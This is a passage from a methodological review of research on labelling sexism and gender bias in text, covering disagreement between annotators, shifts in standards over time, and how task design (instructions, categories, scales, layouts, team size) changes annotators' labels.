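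Some of the spread is luck, because each annotator read only about 57 tweets. If everybody had the same tendency to say "sexist", their rates would still vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.418 × 0.582 / 57) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. Nearly everyone would then have a rate between 22% and 61%. The averages and spreads that Mohammadi and colleagues give for subgroups of annotators imply an actual standard deviation of about 16 points. Removing the sampling error leaves about 14 or 15, so most of the variation is real.

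Some of this variation may come from the tweets rather than the annotators. The English annotators worked in 58 groups of six, and no two groups read the same tweet. The 6.5-point figure accounts for differences between the groups' tweets if the organisers distributed the tweets at random, but not if one group received a batch about a single controversy. The 2025 model compares annotators who read the same tweets, and it still shows large differences between annotators.

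The 2026 study sorted the annotators into three clusters, mainly by how often they said "sexist" and how often they agreed with the majority of their group.

| Cluster | Annotators | Average share labelled "sexist" | Average agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75 | 21.5% | 86.5% |
| Middle | 224 | 43.8% | 86.8% |
| High | 49 | 63.5% | 72.4% |

Most of the 49 people in the high cluster probably had a lower threshold for labelling a tweet sexist, though a few may have answered carelessly. In a test sample of the English tweets, the majority label was "sexist" for 39%. Someone who agreed with all of those labels and added enough of their own to reach 63.5% would match the majority on about 76% of tweets. Someone who answered at random at the same rate would match it on about 47%, or somewhat more because the majority includes their own vote. The cluster's actual agreement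 was 72.4%, much closer to the first figure, but the lowest individual agreement was 43.5%.

Demographics hardly predicted which cluster a person belonged to. Mohammadi and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The highest value was 0.13, for ethnicity, and the values for gender and age were below 0.07. None of the associations was statistically significant. Women and men can therefore be very similar on average even though individual women differ widely from each other, as they did in Edinburgh.

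The clusters are convenient divisions rather than natural types of people. For the Spanish annotators, two clusters scored best on the usual statistical criterion, but the researchers chose three because two would have grouped someone who used the "sexist" label 7% of the time with someone who used it 89% of the time.

Saying that a person's habits predict their labels is also somewhat circular, because the researchers calculated the habits from those same labels. A fairer test would measure how often each annotator chose "sexist" on half of their tweets and use that rate to predict their labels on the other half. Even if the predictions were accurate, they would not explain why one person chooses "sexist" three times as often as another. Some annotators may have missed the instruction to include tweets that condemn sexism.

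### Attitudes, and a crowd that hardly agreed

Attitudes are a plausible explanation, given how well they predicted students' ratings in the psychological surveys. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues tested this on annotators in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*. They took 1,200 posts from EDOS and 400 from DOM (Detection of Online Misogyny), the Reddit dataset by Guest and colleagues. They recruited 43 people in Britain, 24 men and 19 women, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These annotators relabelled the EDOS posts for sexism and the DOM posts for misogyny, and each post received up to 23 labels.

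The workers also filled in three questionnaires. The first measured right-wing authoritarianism, or support for obedience, tradition and strict laws. The second measured social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy that Douglas and Sutton also measured. The third measured neosexism, which is close to modern sexism and includes the beliefs that women are easily offended and that feminists exaggerate. Jiang and colleagues divided the scores into bands and used a mixed-effects model to compare the other bands with the moderate one.

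| Group | Compared with | Odds of a "sexist" or "misogynistic" label | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | Moderate | 13.6 times | 0.039 |
| Very high authoritarianism | Moderate | 2.1 times | 0.82 |
| High social dominance | Moderate | 0.18 times | 0.039 |
| High neosexism | Moderate | 0.21 times | 0.039 |
| Men | Women | 3.2 times | 0.073 |

The results for social dominance and neosexism are what one would expect from the surveys, but the result for authoritarianism is more surprising. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the link between authoritarianism and benevolent sexism may help explain it. Perhaps people who value respectability and protecting women object more to crude posts about women.

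These effects are all very imprecise because the 43 people were spread over several bands, with only a few in each. For high authoritarianism, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 89 times the odds. It is also odd that very high authoritarianism had no significant effect, and that workers with low neosexism or low social dominance did not use the label more than those with moderate scores.

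A bigger problem is that the workers hardly agreed with one another. Alpha was 0.02, so knowing one worker's label for a post was almost no help in predicting another's. The workers' majority labelled 503 of the 1,600 posts sexist or misogynistic, compared with 346 in the original datasets. The new majority labels matched the original ones on 70.8% of posts (alpha 0.25). Given the two totals, the workers' majority must have rejected about 155 of the 346 original positives and added about 312 others. A more varied group of people may recognise more sexism, but a lower threshold cannot be the main explanation for these differences, because people who merely had a lower threshold would have kept nearly all of the 346.

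Random answers could have produced a similar share of posts with a positive majority. The baseline scores that Jiang and colleagues report for their classifiers imply that about 43% of the workers' individual labels were positive. If every worker had ignored the posts and chosen the positive label 43% of the time, 23 votes per post would have produced a positive majority for about a quarter of the posts, compared with the actual 31%. The workers also chose the positive label at nearly the same rate for the EDOS posts (about 44%) and the DOM posts (about 40%), although the original labels were positive for 25% of the EDOS posts and 12% of the DOM posts.

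Real differences of opinion probably lowered alpha somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a value this low. EXIST's annotators came from 45 countries, yet in English they matched their group's majority 85% of the time on average. EDOS's own trained annotators also agreed with each other far more than these workers did.

Other details suggest careless answers too. Eighteen of the 43 workers described themselves as bisexual, a far larger share than in the British population. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that Mechanical Turk workers may give unreliable personal information. (They also report a standard deviation of 5.19 for answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where it cannot be much more than 3.)

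Careless workers could even have created some of the links with attitudes. A person who clicks at random will usually score near the middle of all three questionnaires, and so fall in the moderate bands that served as the comparison. That person will also call about half the posts sexist, which is far too many. According to the model, a woman with moderate scores on everything used the positive label about 70% of the time. Workers with high social dominance or neosexism scores may therefore have used the label less partly because more of them were paying attention. This would not explain why workers with high authoritarianism scores used it more.

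The pilot for this project, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), is another reason for doubt. In it, 41 Mechanical Turk workers in Britain relabelled 400 EDOS posts, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.11). Authoritarianism had almost no correlation with how often workers labelled posts "sexist" (0.08). Social dominance had a correlation of 0.42, which was not significant but was in the opposite direction from the later result. Men again tended to use the label more than women, but this difference was not significant either.

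Questionnaires about society in general may be poor predictors of how someone judges a particular statement. *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* used more specific questions. Women and men judged how hateful they found each of the 400 assertions targeting women in its FEMHATE dataset, and whether they agreed with it. Women and men gave consistent judgements of the extreme cases.

Assertions counted as hateful only if agreement with them was low. Low agreement was not enough, though, since people can think a claim about women is false without thinking it hateful. A classifier based on the agreement judgements predicted hatefulness much better than one based on the words of the assertions. Swim and colleagues found something similar among students, who tended not to call a belief sexist if they held it themselves, although hatefulness is narrower than sexism.

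## Evidence that judgements change over time

A text may also get a different label because someone reads it twenty years later. Four separate changes can cause this, and they are easy to confuse.

| Change | Example | Data needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| A word changes meaning | "Queer" once mostly meant "odd" | Dated examples of how writers used the word |
| Generations differ | People born in 1990 object to a phrase that people born in 1950 accept | Surveys at several dates, reaching the same birth years at different ages |
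| Public norms move | People of all ages come to object to "chairman" | The same questions, put to similar groups at different dates |
| One person's standard shifts | An annotator applies the label more readily after a month of reading sexist posts | The same person's labels for the same texts at two dates |

Participants at the Edinburgh workshop discussed how "mistress" had become offensive and "queer" less so. These changes are partly changes in meaning. A mistress could once be a woman who ran a household or a school, and someone who called a woman "queer" in a letter of 1900 probably meant that she was odd. A reader who doesn't know this will misread the text, whatever their views on gender. Old letters and dictionaries can usually resolve that kind of disagreement. They are less help with the catalogue description that calls a sitter in a group portrait "his mistress", because its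 meaning is clear and readers disagree about whether it describes her fairly.

### Why one survey cannot separate ageing from generation

*Women's Attitudes Toward Sexist/Nonsexist Language Across the Lifespan* (Nagle, 2008) surveyed 165 women aged 20 to 88. Earlier researchers, mostly studying students, had found that younger people cared less about sexist language. Some thought public concern had declined since the 1970s, while others thought women notice unequal language only once they start work.

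Nagle's questionnaire defined sexist language as wording that unnecessarily distinguishes between women and men, or that excludes, trivialises or diminishes either. It covered beliefs about such language, recognition of four examples of it, and willingness to use alternatives. Total scores could range from 21 to 105, and higher scores meant more support for nonsexist language.

Neither age in years (p = .10) nor years spent in work had a significant effect on the total. But when Nagle sorted the women into three age groups, those aged 22 or under averaged 56.6, those aged 23 to 59 averaged 66.1, and those aged 60 or over averaged 67.9 (p = .034). These averages imply that the youngest group contained only about 20 women, so the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap between them and everyone else is wide, from about 2 to 17 points. Nagle also recruited many of the women through a college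 sorority. Sorority members made up 72% of the students and tended to have lower scores.

Nagle suggests that the age effect in earlier research may really be an effect of generation. Her data can't show this, because in a single survey a person's birth year is the survey year minus their age. Her "generations" are age groups, so the two analyses differ only in how they treat age. One tests for a steady rise with age, and the other allows a jump after 22.

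A second survey would help. Suppose that in 2008 women aged about 20 averaged 57 and women aged about 40 averaged 66, and that researchers repeated the survey in 2028.

| Cause of the gap in 2008 | Women of about 20 in 2028 | Women of about 40 in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | 57 | 66 |
| Generation | Unknown, because they are a new generation | 57 |

Even this might not separate the effect of ageing from that of changing norms. If a shift in public norms had raised everyone's score by 9 points in the meantime, the women who were 20 in 2008 would score 66 even if ageing had no effect. Any two of age, birth year and survey date determine the third, so to tell their effects apart researchers need several surveys and an assumption from outside the data, for example that ageing has little effect after 40.

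Fan and Lawyer (2024), in *Attitudes toward sexist/nonsexist language in Chinese*, found the opposite pattern among 303 people born in mainland China between 1980 and 2004. A person 20 years older scored about 13 points lower on a scale from 0 to 240, with gender, education and beliefs about sexism held constant. They attribute this to age itself, arguing that all their participants grew up in a similarly stable and prosperous country. But they also say that researchers in China compare people by decade of birth because the society has developed so fast, so a generational difference is quite plausible.

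Ageing alone would probably shift judgements in the same direction in both studies. The conflicting results therefore favour generation or local circumstances as an explanation, although the two questionnaires and samples also differed in other ways.

For annotation, the results on recognising sexist language matter more than the totals. Nagle found no link between age and recognition. Fan and Lawyer found no significant link either, and saw an age effect only in beliefs about whether to reform the language. Nagle measured recognition with only four examples and Fan and Lawyer with eight, so both could have missed a modest difference. But age also had no significant effect on the labels in EXIST. People of different ages may disagree more about whether to replace a phrase than about whether it is sexist.

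### Countries that changed their language at different times

Researchers who lack old surveys to compare with new ones sometimes compare places where a reform happened early with places where it happened late. In *Sexism and Attitudes Toward Gender-Neutral Language*, the British students had grown up with the earliest reforms. Guidelines for English date from the 1970s, and a 1975 British law restricted job titles such as "salesman" in advertisements. German-speaking Switzerland followed mostly in the 1990s, while French-speaking Switzerland had hardly begun.

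British students rated examples of disputed wording as more sexist than the Swiss did, with an average of 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.53. This is a moderate difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The two Swiss groups did not differ significantly, either in recognising sexist wording or in attitudes to reform. This is evidence against the date of reform as the reason, because in that case the German-speaking Swiss should have come between the British and the other Swiss group, as the researchers had predicted.

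Something else about Britain or the English language could therefore explain the result. The students also did not all rate the same sentences, because the researchers had to adapt the English examples that don't work in French or German. The researchers conclude that opposition to gender-neutral language is likely to decrease over time, "as shown by" the British students' attitudes. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that Swiss attitudes will follow British ones. Asking Swiss students the same questions again would test it.

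### Shifts within one person

A person's standard may shift within days. In the first two experiments in *Seeing the unseen* (Becker and Swim, 2011), American and German students kept an online diary for a week. Some recorded sexist incidents, while others recorded everyday stress or their conversations with women and men. Afterwards, the women who had recorded sexism agreed less with modern and benevolent sexist beliefs than the other women did.

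In the second experiment, the women who had recorded sexism also judged men with such beliefs more negatively when they read short profiles of them. This part of the study is the most like annotation, because the participants were judging a text.

Recording sexism made no difference to men's beliefs in the first experiment. In the second, the diary also included a question about how the target of each incident had felt, and men who kept it agreed less with modern sexist beliefs, but no less with benevolent ones. A third experiment, with 141 students, confirmed that men's beliefs could change when they both noticed sexism and empathised with its target.

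Becker and Swim assigned students to the diaries at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence of an average effect. But they didn't measure beliefs before the diary week, so we can't tell how many students changed or by how much. They also excluded 40 of the 160 students in the first experiment for not completing the diaries correctly. If students with sexist beliefs were especially likely to give up on the sexism diary, this would exaggerate the effect. In the second experiment the difference was still there a week later, but researchers may use a dataset for years.

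The diaries directed people's attention to sexism, but a person's standard might also depend on how common the examples are. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue dots became rarer for some students, who then started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning students in advance nor paying them to be consistent removed the effect. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

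Levari and colleagues found the same widening with threatening faces and with research proposals. In the experiment on proposals, 84 students decided which studies an ethics board should allow. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching.

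One explanation is that people judge an item partly by its rank among those they have seen recently. A dot on the border between blue and purple is bluer than about 50% of the others when half the dots are blue, but bluer than 94% of them when only 6% are blue.

None of these experiments tested judgements of gender bias, although FEE's commentary on the findings, *Why Racism and Sexism Never Diminish* (2019), applies them to sexism. *Prevalence Induced Concept Change In Gender Perceptions* comes closer, but its 300 participants judged how masculine or feminine faces and objects looked, not whether anything was biased. Levari and colleagues tested the warnings and payments only with dots, so an annotator who tries to be consistent about sexism might succeed. They take no position on whether widening a concept such as prejudice is good or bad.

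In a university release published by Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert said nobody yet knew what could prevent the effect. Later work suggests it depends on the circumstances. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category included more extreme examples. They also cite experiments in which it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's, and question whether it is a general feature of how people categorise. The 2018 experiments still need independent replication, and FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on a site for coordinating replications, includes a request for collaborators.

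A large body of research has found the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching for a target in an image miss more of them when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to say they have found one. Either effect could occur in annotation, depending on the task. Annotators who answer yes or no about a series of short posts are doing a task like Levari's, and might apply the label more broadly as sexist posts become rare. Scanning a long archive catalogue for the occasional biased phrase is more like a visual search, so annotators might miss more of those phrases.

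If Levari's effect applies to sexism, the way researchers select texts would influence the labels. The MuDAS researchers deliberately raised the share of comments that were likely to be sexist. Their annotators might then have been less likely to call a borderline comment sexist than if they had read a typical mix of comments.

### Judging old speeches today

In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026) studied 6,531 speeches from 1809 to 2004 that their search had picked out as possibly about votes for women. Two researchers, a man and a woman, independently labelled a random 300 of them, with separate labels for hostile and benevolent sexism. Half the speeches were longer than 890 words, and each researcher spent about 40 hours labelling.

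Before the two annotators discussed their labels, kappa was 0.27 for benevolent sexism, 0.30 for hostile sexism and 0.34 for any sexism. The label's rarity lowers these scores somewhat. After discussion, 66 of the 300 speeches were labelled sexist. If each annotator had initially marked about that many as sexist, a kappa of 0.34 would mean that they agreed on about 77% of the speeches. But both would have marked only about 32 of the roughly 100 speeches that at least one of them marked.

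Old-fashioned English is unlikely to be the main reason the annotators disagreed about whether the speeches were sexist. They reached a kappa of 0.64 on whether the speaker in the same speeches was for or against women's political rights, so they evidently understood most of what they read.

In one disputed speech from 1941, Ernest Bevin announced that married women would be exempt from compulsory military service. One annotator labelled the speech benevolent sexism, and the other found no sexism in it. They agreed on benevolent sexism because the policy excluded women, whatever its intention.

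Annotators' knowledge of the period also affects their labels. In 1913 F. E. Smith told the Commons that nobody dared fight an election on female suffrage. The annotators disagreed about this speech, then gave Smith the benefit of the doubt and recorded him as supporting women's rights and showing no sexism. Smith was a prominent opponent of votes for women, so recording him as a supporter of women's rights was almost certainly wrong.

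The labelling instructions that Khursheed and colleagues describe do not specify whether to judge a speech by the standards of its own time or of the present, but they use definitions from a psychological questionnaire published in 1996, which suggests a modern standard. The choice of standard can reverse a label. For example, in 1867 Sir George Bowyer supported votes for women but thought it "manifestly indecorous" for them to attend the hustings, the public platforms where elections took place. He suggested voting papers so that "the sex" could take part without going there.

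By present standards this is benevolent sexism, and Khursheed and colleagues classify it that way. Most MPs in 1867 did not want women to vote, so by their standards Bowyer was unusually favourable to women, and "the sex" was then an ordinary expression for women. But people in 1867 disagreed too. A campaigner for women's suffrage might have found Bowyer's concern for decorum as patronising as a modern reader does, so an annotator told to use "the standards of the time" would still have to decide whose standards to use.

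What a trend means also depends on the standard used to judge the speeches. Khursheed and colleagues report that hostile sexism appeared in 60% of sexist speeches from 1870–1899 but in only 27–30% of those after 1929. These figures come from labels by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found fewer than half of the cases that annotators had marked. Under one fixed standard, the fall suggests that MPs changed how they spoke. If each speech were judged by the standards of its own decade, the figures would measure the gap between what speakers said and what their colleagues found acceptable, and that gap might not have changed at all.

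Khursheed and colleagues showed the annotators the speeches in random order. If the annotators had worked from the oldest speech to the newest, any gradual shift in their own standards would have looked like a change in Parliament.

### Two dates for every label

A label therefore needs two dates, one for the text and one for the judgement. To see what can go wrong without them, suppose that researchers collect 100 texts written in 1985 and 100 written in 2025, and that readers in 2025 have a lower threshold for calling a text biased than readers in 1985 had.

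| | Labelled biased by readers in 1985 | Labelled biased by readers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 texts from 1985 | 30 | 50 |
| 100 texts from 2025 | 15 | 30 |

Bias has fallen by either standard, from 30 biased texts to 15 by the 1985 standard and from 50 to 30 by the 2025 standard. Labelling each set only in the year it was written would hide this, because both sets would have 30 texts labelled as biased. Nobody in 1985 could have read the texts from 2025, so the only practical way to detect the fall is to have people in 2025 relabel the old texts. A classifier trained on the 1985 labels would have the opposite problem, because it would keep applying the 1985 standard to new texts.

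Archive descriptions need a third date, because a cataloguer in 1970 may have described a letter from 1820. If the description contains the word "mistress", a reader needs to know whether the letter writer or the cataloguer chose it.

Relabelling old texts shows whether judgements have changed over time only if little else differs between the two rounds of labelling. Jiang and colleagues published new labels for EDOS posts one year after the original dataset, and for the Reddit posts three years after. Their crowdworkers hardly agreed with each other, so the passage of time is the least likely explanation for the labels that changed.

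A better test would give the same texts and instructions to some of the original annotators and to new people chosen in the same way. Changes in the original annotators' labels would suggest that individuals had changed their judgements. If the new annotators' labels differed from those given in the first round by people of the same age, differences between generations or changes in public norms would be more likely causes. Researchers would also have to allow for ordinary inconsistency, since MuDAS annotators changed some of their labels even within one project. Inconsistency should change labels in both directions, whereas a lower threshold for calling a text sexist would mostly change "not sexist" to "sexist".

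Murdock and Forsyth's 1985 study would be a convenient place to start because they published the average rating for each of their 30 sentences. Researchers could ask evening students today to rate the same sentences and see whether "chairman" still gets such a low rating.

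## Experiments on instructions, rating scales and numbers of annotators

A repeat of Murdock and Forsyth's study would need the original question as well as the original sentences, because people's answers depend partly on how researchers ask. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give similar groups of people the same texts and change one feature of the task. Most of these experiments used tweets that might contain hate speech or offensive language. The experiments can show that a feature of the task affects judgements, but the effect could be larger or smaller for gender-biased descriptions.

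### Asking for an opinion or giving a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested instructions for labelling hate speech. They recruited 60 people in Britain through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
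|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The scores imply that each group used the more common of the two labels about 80% of the time, so annotators would have agreed about 67% to 71% of the time by chance alone. People who gave their own views agreed only slightly more often than that.

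The detailed guidelines were what raised agreement, since the group with the short definition answered the same question and agreed no more than people giving their own opinions. Those two groups also tended to disagree about the same tweets. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views.

Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the low kappas. All three groups came from the same website, and careless people could not have agreed on 94% of the tweets. Still, asking people for a personal opinion may make them less careful, because no answer can be wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of guidelines, though, because Röttger and colleagues chose only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. In an ordinary sample, people giving their own views would have agreed more often.

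Röttger and colleagues distinguish "descriptive" annotation, in which annotators give their opinions, from "prescriptive" annotation, in which they apply a rule, and advise researchers to choose one deliberately. Kirk and colleagues chose the prescriptive approach for EDOS, while *Fifty Shades of Bias* classes gender-bias annotation as descriptive.

High agreement under a rule shows that annotators followed it, but not that the rule is right. Suppose one team labels a catalogue description biased whenever it mentions a woman's marriage, and another only when the description contains an insult. Each team could reach a kappa near 1 among its own annotators, but the two teams would give the note on Dr Anderson opposite labels. Psychologists call consistency "reliability" and measuring the right thing "validity". *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies both ideas to labels.

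Annotators may even follow a rule they disagree with. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers about labelling hate speech. One said she follows the instructions even though she doesn't always think the result is hate speech. Another avoided subjective answers because some employers on the site refuse to pay for them. Researchers who ask workers for their own opinions may therefore not get them, since a worker who fears losing pay has a reason to guess what the researchers want.

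Guidelines may not affect all annotators equally. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a 2022 study in which demographic groups responded in systematically different ways even to well-designed tasks.

### Offering more categories

Hettiachchi and colleagues also had 109 other workers label tweets for misogynistic hate speech, which is a much narrower category than gender bias. Each worker labelled 15 tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", then labelled 15 different tweets as either "not hate speech" or one of five kinds of hate speech, such as sexualised abuse. Two researchers and a legal expert had already labelled all the tweets.

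| Tweets | Labelled hate speech, two options | Labelled hate speech, six options |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech according to the experts | 50% | 75% |
| Not hate speech according to the experts | 28% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 59% |

With more options, the workers labelled tweets as hate speech more readily but were hardly any better at recognising it. The gap between how often they applied the label to tweets that experts considered hateful and to other tweets only grew from 23 to 25 percentage points. Seeing a list of five kinds of hate speech may make workers think that it is common, or give them a category for a tweet that is merely unpleasant.

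Careless clicking could also have contributed. Someone who clicks at random will choose hate speech half the time with two options and five-sixths of the time with six. But the workers initially called only 28% of the non-hateful tweets hate speech, so at most about 55% of their labels could have been random. Random clicking could therefore explain at most 18 points of the 23-point increase.

Every worker did the two-option task first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result too. A better experiment would reverse the order for half the workers. If the effect is real and extends to archive descriptions, annotators who choose from a list of types of bias will find more bias than annotators who answer yes or no.

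Dutta and colleagues suggest that having many categories can also affect agreement. Alpha was only 0.09 for the exact category but 0.16 when all five kinds of hate speech counted as one, about the same as the 0.15 for the two-option task.

### Choosing the most and least biased statement

*Fifty Shades of Bias*, which did study gender bias, used best-worst scaling. Annotators saw statements in sets of four and picked the most and least biased in each set. If someone picks A as the most biased and D as the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, while B and C rank above D. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C.

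The researchers arranged their 1,000 statements into 2,000 sets of four, so that each statement appeared in eight sets. Two or three of the 20 annotators judged each set, which gave 16 to 24 judgements per statement. A statement that annotators picked as most biased in 12 of 24 judgements and as least biased in 3 would score (12 − 3) / 24, or 0.375. The researchers then converted the scores, which could range from −1 to 1, to a scale of 0 to 1, so this statement would score 0.69. On the new scale, a sentence about clay taking shape under a man's skilled hands scored 0.08, one about a teenage girl gossiping and giggling with friends scored 0.5, and one calling males the superior gender scored 1.

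These scores rank the statements but do not show which are biased, because annotators had to pick a most biased statement even when all four were harmless. To describe the results, the researchers divided the statements into three groups, with boundaries at 0.316 and 0.579 that they chose after reading the statements. The method therefore still needed a threshold, which the researchers set instead of the annotators.

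Best-worst scaling would also be harder to use in an archive, because an annotator would have to keep four long biographical notes in mind rather than four sentences.

### Why a reliable score can hide disagreement

*Fifty Shades of Bias* reports a split-half reliability of 0.86. To calculate it, the researchers randomly split the judgements of each set in half, used each half to score all the statements, and correlated the two lists of scores. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations.

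This is not a measure of how well two individuals agree. Each score combines many judgements, so individual differences partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when single ratings have a correlation of r:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If 12 people's ratings correlate with each other at only 0.3, the average of their ratings has a reliability of (12 × 0.3) / (1 + 11 × 0.3), or 0.84.

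| Raters | Reliability of their average if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.91 |

The formula can also be used to estimate the correlation between single judgements from a split-half reliability. Each half of the *Fifty Shades of Bias* data had about 10.6 judgements per statement, so a reliability of 0.86 implies a correlation of only about 0.37 between single judgements. This is a rough estimate, because the annotators chose among four statements rather than rating each one separately. Still, a split-half reliability of 0.86 doesn't require individuals to agree closely.

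The reliability estimate of 0.86 may be somewhat too high, because both halves used the same sets of four statements. A statement that happened to appear mostly among mild ones would look more biased in both halves. But the complete scores use twice as many judgements as each half, so their reliability should be above 0.86.

A reliable average can also describe an opinion that nobody holds. Suppose half of all readers think "chairman" is very biased and the other half see nothing wrong with it. The average from any large group of raters would be near the middle of the scale, so the score would be highly reliable. The *Fifty Shades of Bias* annotators all worked at Microsoft Research India, so the reliability figure is evidence that similar colleagues would produce a similar ranking, but not that people elsewhere would.

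### How many annotators are enough

In *Social or Individual Disagreement?*, Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues had 76 first-year psychology students label 210 Spanish jokes as sexist or not. The researchers had selected only jokes that conveyed prejudice against women, and 81% of the students' labels were "sexist".

They then drew random groups of 3 to 45 students, 10,000 for each size, and measured the agreement within each group. Agreement varied widely among small groups and less as the groups grew. The researchers judged that 12 annotators were enough for a stable figure.

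Chulvi and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes from people's social positions rather than individual differences, because adding people beyond 12 does not increase it. This doesn't follow, because two people from a random group of three are as likely to agree as two people from a random group of 45. Average agreement would stay about the same whatever caused the disagreement.

The figure of 12 also depends on the method. The researchers looked for the "knee" of a curve, the point where it stops falling steeply and starts to level off. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's size. For any curve that falls this way from 3 to 45 annotators, one common method, which picks the point farthest from a straight line joining the curve's ends, would put the knee at about 13. If the curve stopped at 20 annotators, the same method would put it at about 8. Twelve is a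 reasonable group size, but this analysis doesn't show that disagreement about sexism has any special property at 12.

In a second analysis, more relevant to what a small team can miss, Chulvi and colleagues sorted the students into four groups by their hostility to feminism and how readily they called jokes sexist. They found that a team of 10 to 12 would usually represent all four groups fairly. A team of three cannot include all four, and three students chosen at random would have a 59% chance of including nobody from the smallest group, which had 12 members, compared with 11% for a team of 12.

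Three annotators can also all agree on a text that readers in general disagree about. The table below shows how often randomly chosen annotators would all give the same label if a fixed share of readers considered a text sexist.

| Share of readers who would say "sexist" | Three annotators all agree | Twelve annotators all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 37% | 1% |
| 80% | 52% | 7% |
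| 90% | 73% | 28% |

Even 12 annotators give only a rough estimate of the share of readers who object to a text. If the true share is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 23 percentage points with 12 annotators and 8 with 100. Three annotators may be enough to identify an open insult, but they are too few to estimate how many readers object when only a minority do.

Agreement depends on who the annotators are as well as how many there are. Chulvi and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected score that stays higher than kappa when one label is very common. AC1 was 0.78 for the 12 students least hostile to feminism and 0.60 for the 12 most hostile. For all 76 students it was 0.63, but the same labels would give a kappa of only about 0.16, so the 0.63 should not be compared with the kappas for EDOS and MuDAS.

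### Screens and the order of questions

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) also used tweets that might contain hate speech or offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to five versions of the task. Each version covered the same 3,000 tweets and used the same definitions.

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
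| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The largest differences, of about 7 percentage points, are unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the smaller ones could be. If these annotators varied as much as the EXIST annotators in how often they apply a label, two random groups of this size could easily differ by 3 points even with identical screens. Kern and colleagues report that the order of the questions across two screens had a highly significant effect on hate speech labels (t = 5.93). But the difference is only 1.4 points, which would give a t of about 2 even if every label were independent.

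Annotators used both labels least often when the questions shared a screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this is also the most common layout, because it needs fewer clicks. However, they describe an earlier experiment in which annotators used the offensive-language label more often when both questions were on one screen (40.0%) than when they were split (35.4% or 33.8%). The effect of a layout is therefore hard to predict, so researchers who ask about stereotypes and omissions on the same screen would have to test whether separate screens change the labels.

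Annotators who judged all their tweets for hate speech and then for offensive language found less offensive language than those who judged offensive language first. Kern and colleagues suggest that the annotators who judged it second may have been tired.

An annotator's label can also depend on the text they labelled just before. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that annotators in three crowdsourced datasets could be more or less likely to give a label if they had just given it. Showing each annotator the texts in a different random order would stop such effects from always falling on the same texts. Röttger and colleagues showed everyone the texts in the same order, which could have raised agreement slightly in all three of their groups.

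### Context and suggested labels

Surrounding words can affect judgements of sexism too. Murdock and Forsyth's participants seemed to give a biased phrase less weight when it appeared in an essay, but context can also make a text seem more sexist. Doughman and Khreich describe a pilot study for the "Call me sexist, but..." dataset, whose tweets all contained that phrase. Annotators tended to assume that whatever followed was sexist, so the researchers removed the phrase and asked annotators to judge only the rest of the tweet.

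Removing the phrase "call me sexist, but" made the labels less dependent on it, but also changed what they measured. A writer who begins with that phrase expects the remark to sound sexist, and a reader on Twitter would have known that. Showing the remarks with the phrase to one random group of annotators and without it to another would measure how much the phrase affects the labels.

*MuSeD* (2025), a dataset of Spanish social media videos, had annotators judge text, audio and video in three separate steps. Comparing the labels from each step could show how often a label depends on a speaker's tone or on the images. But if the same person does all three, their first answer may influence the later ones.

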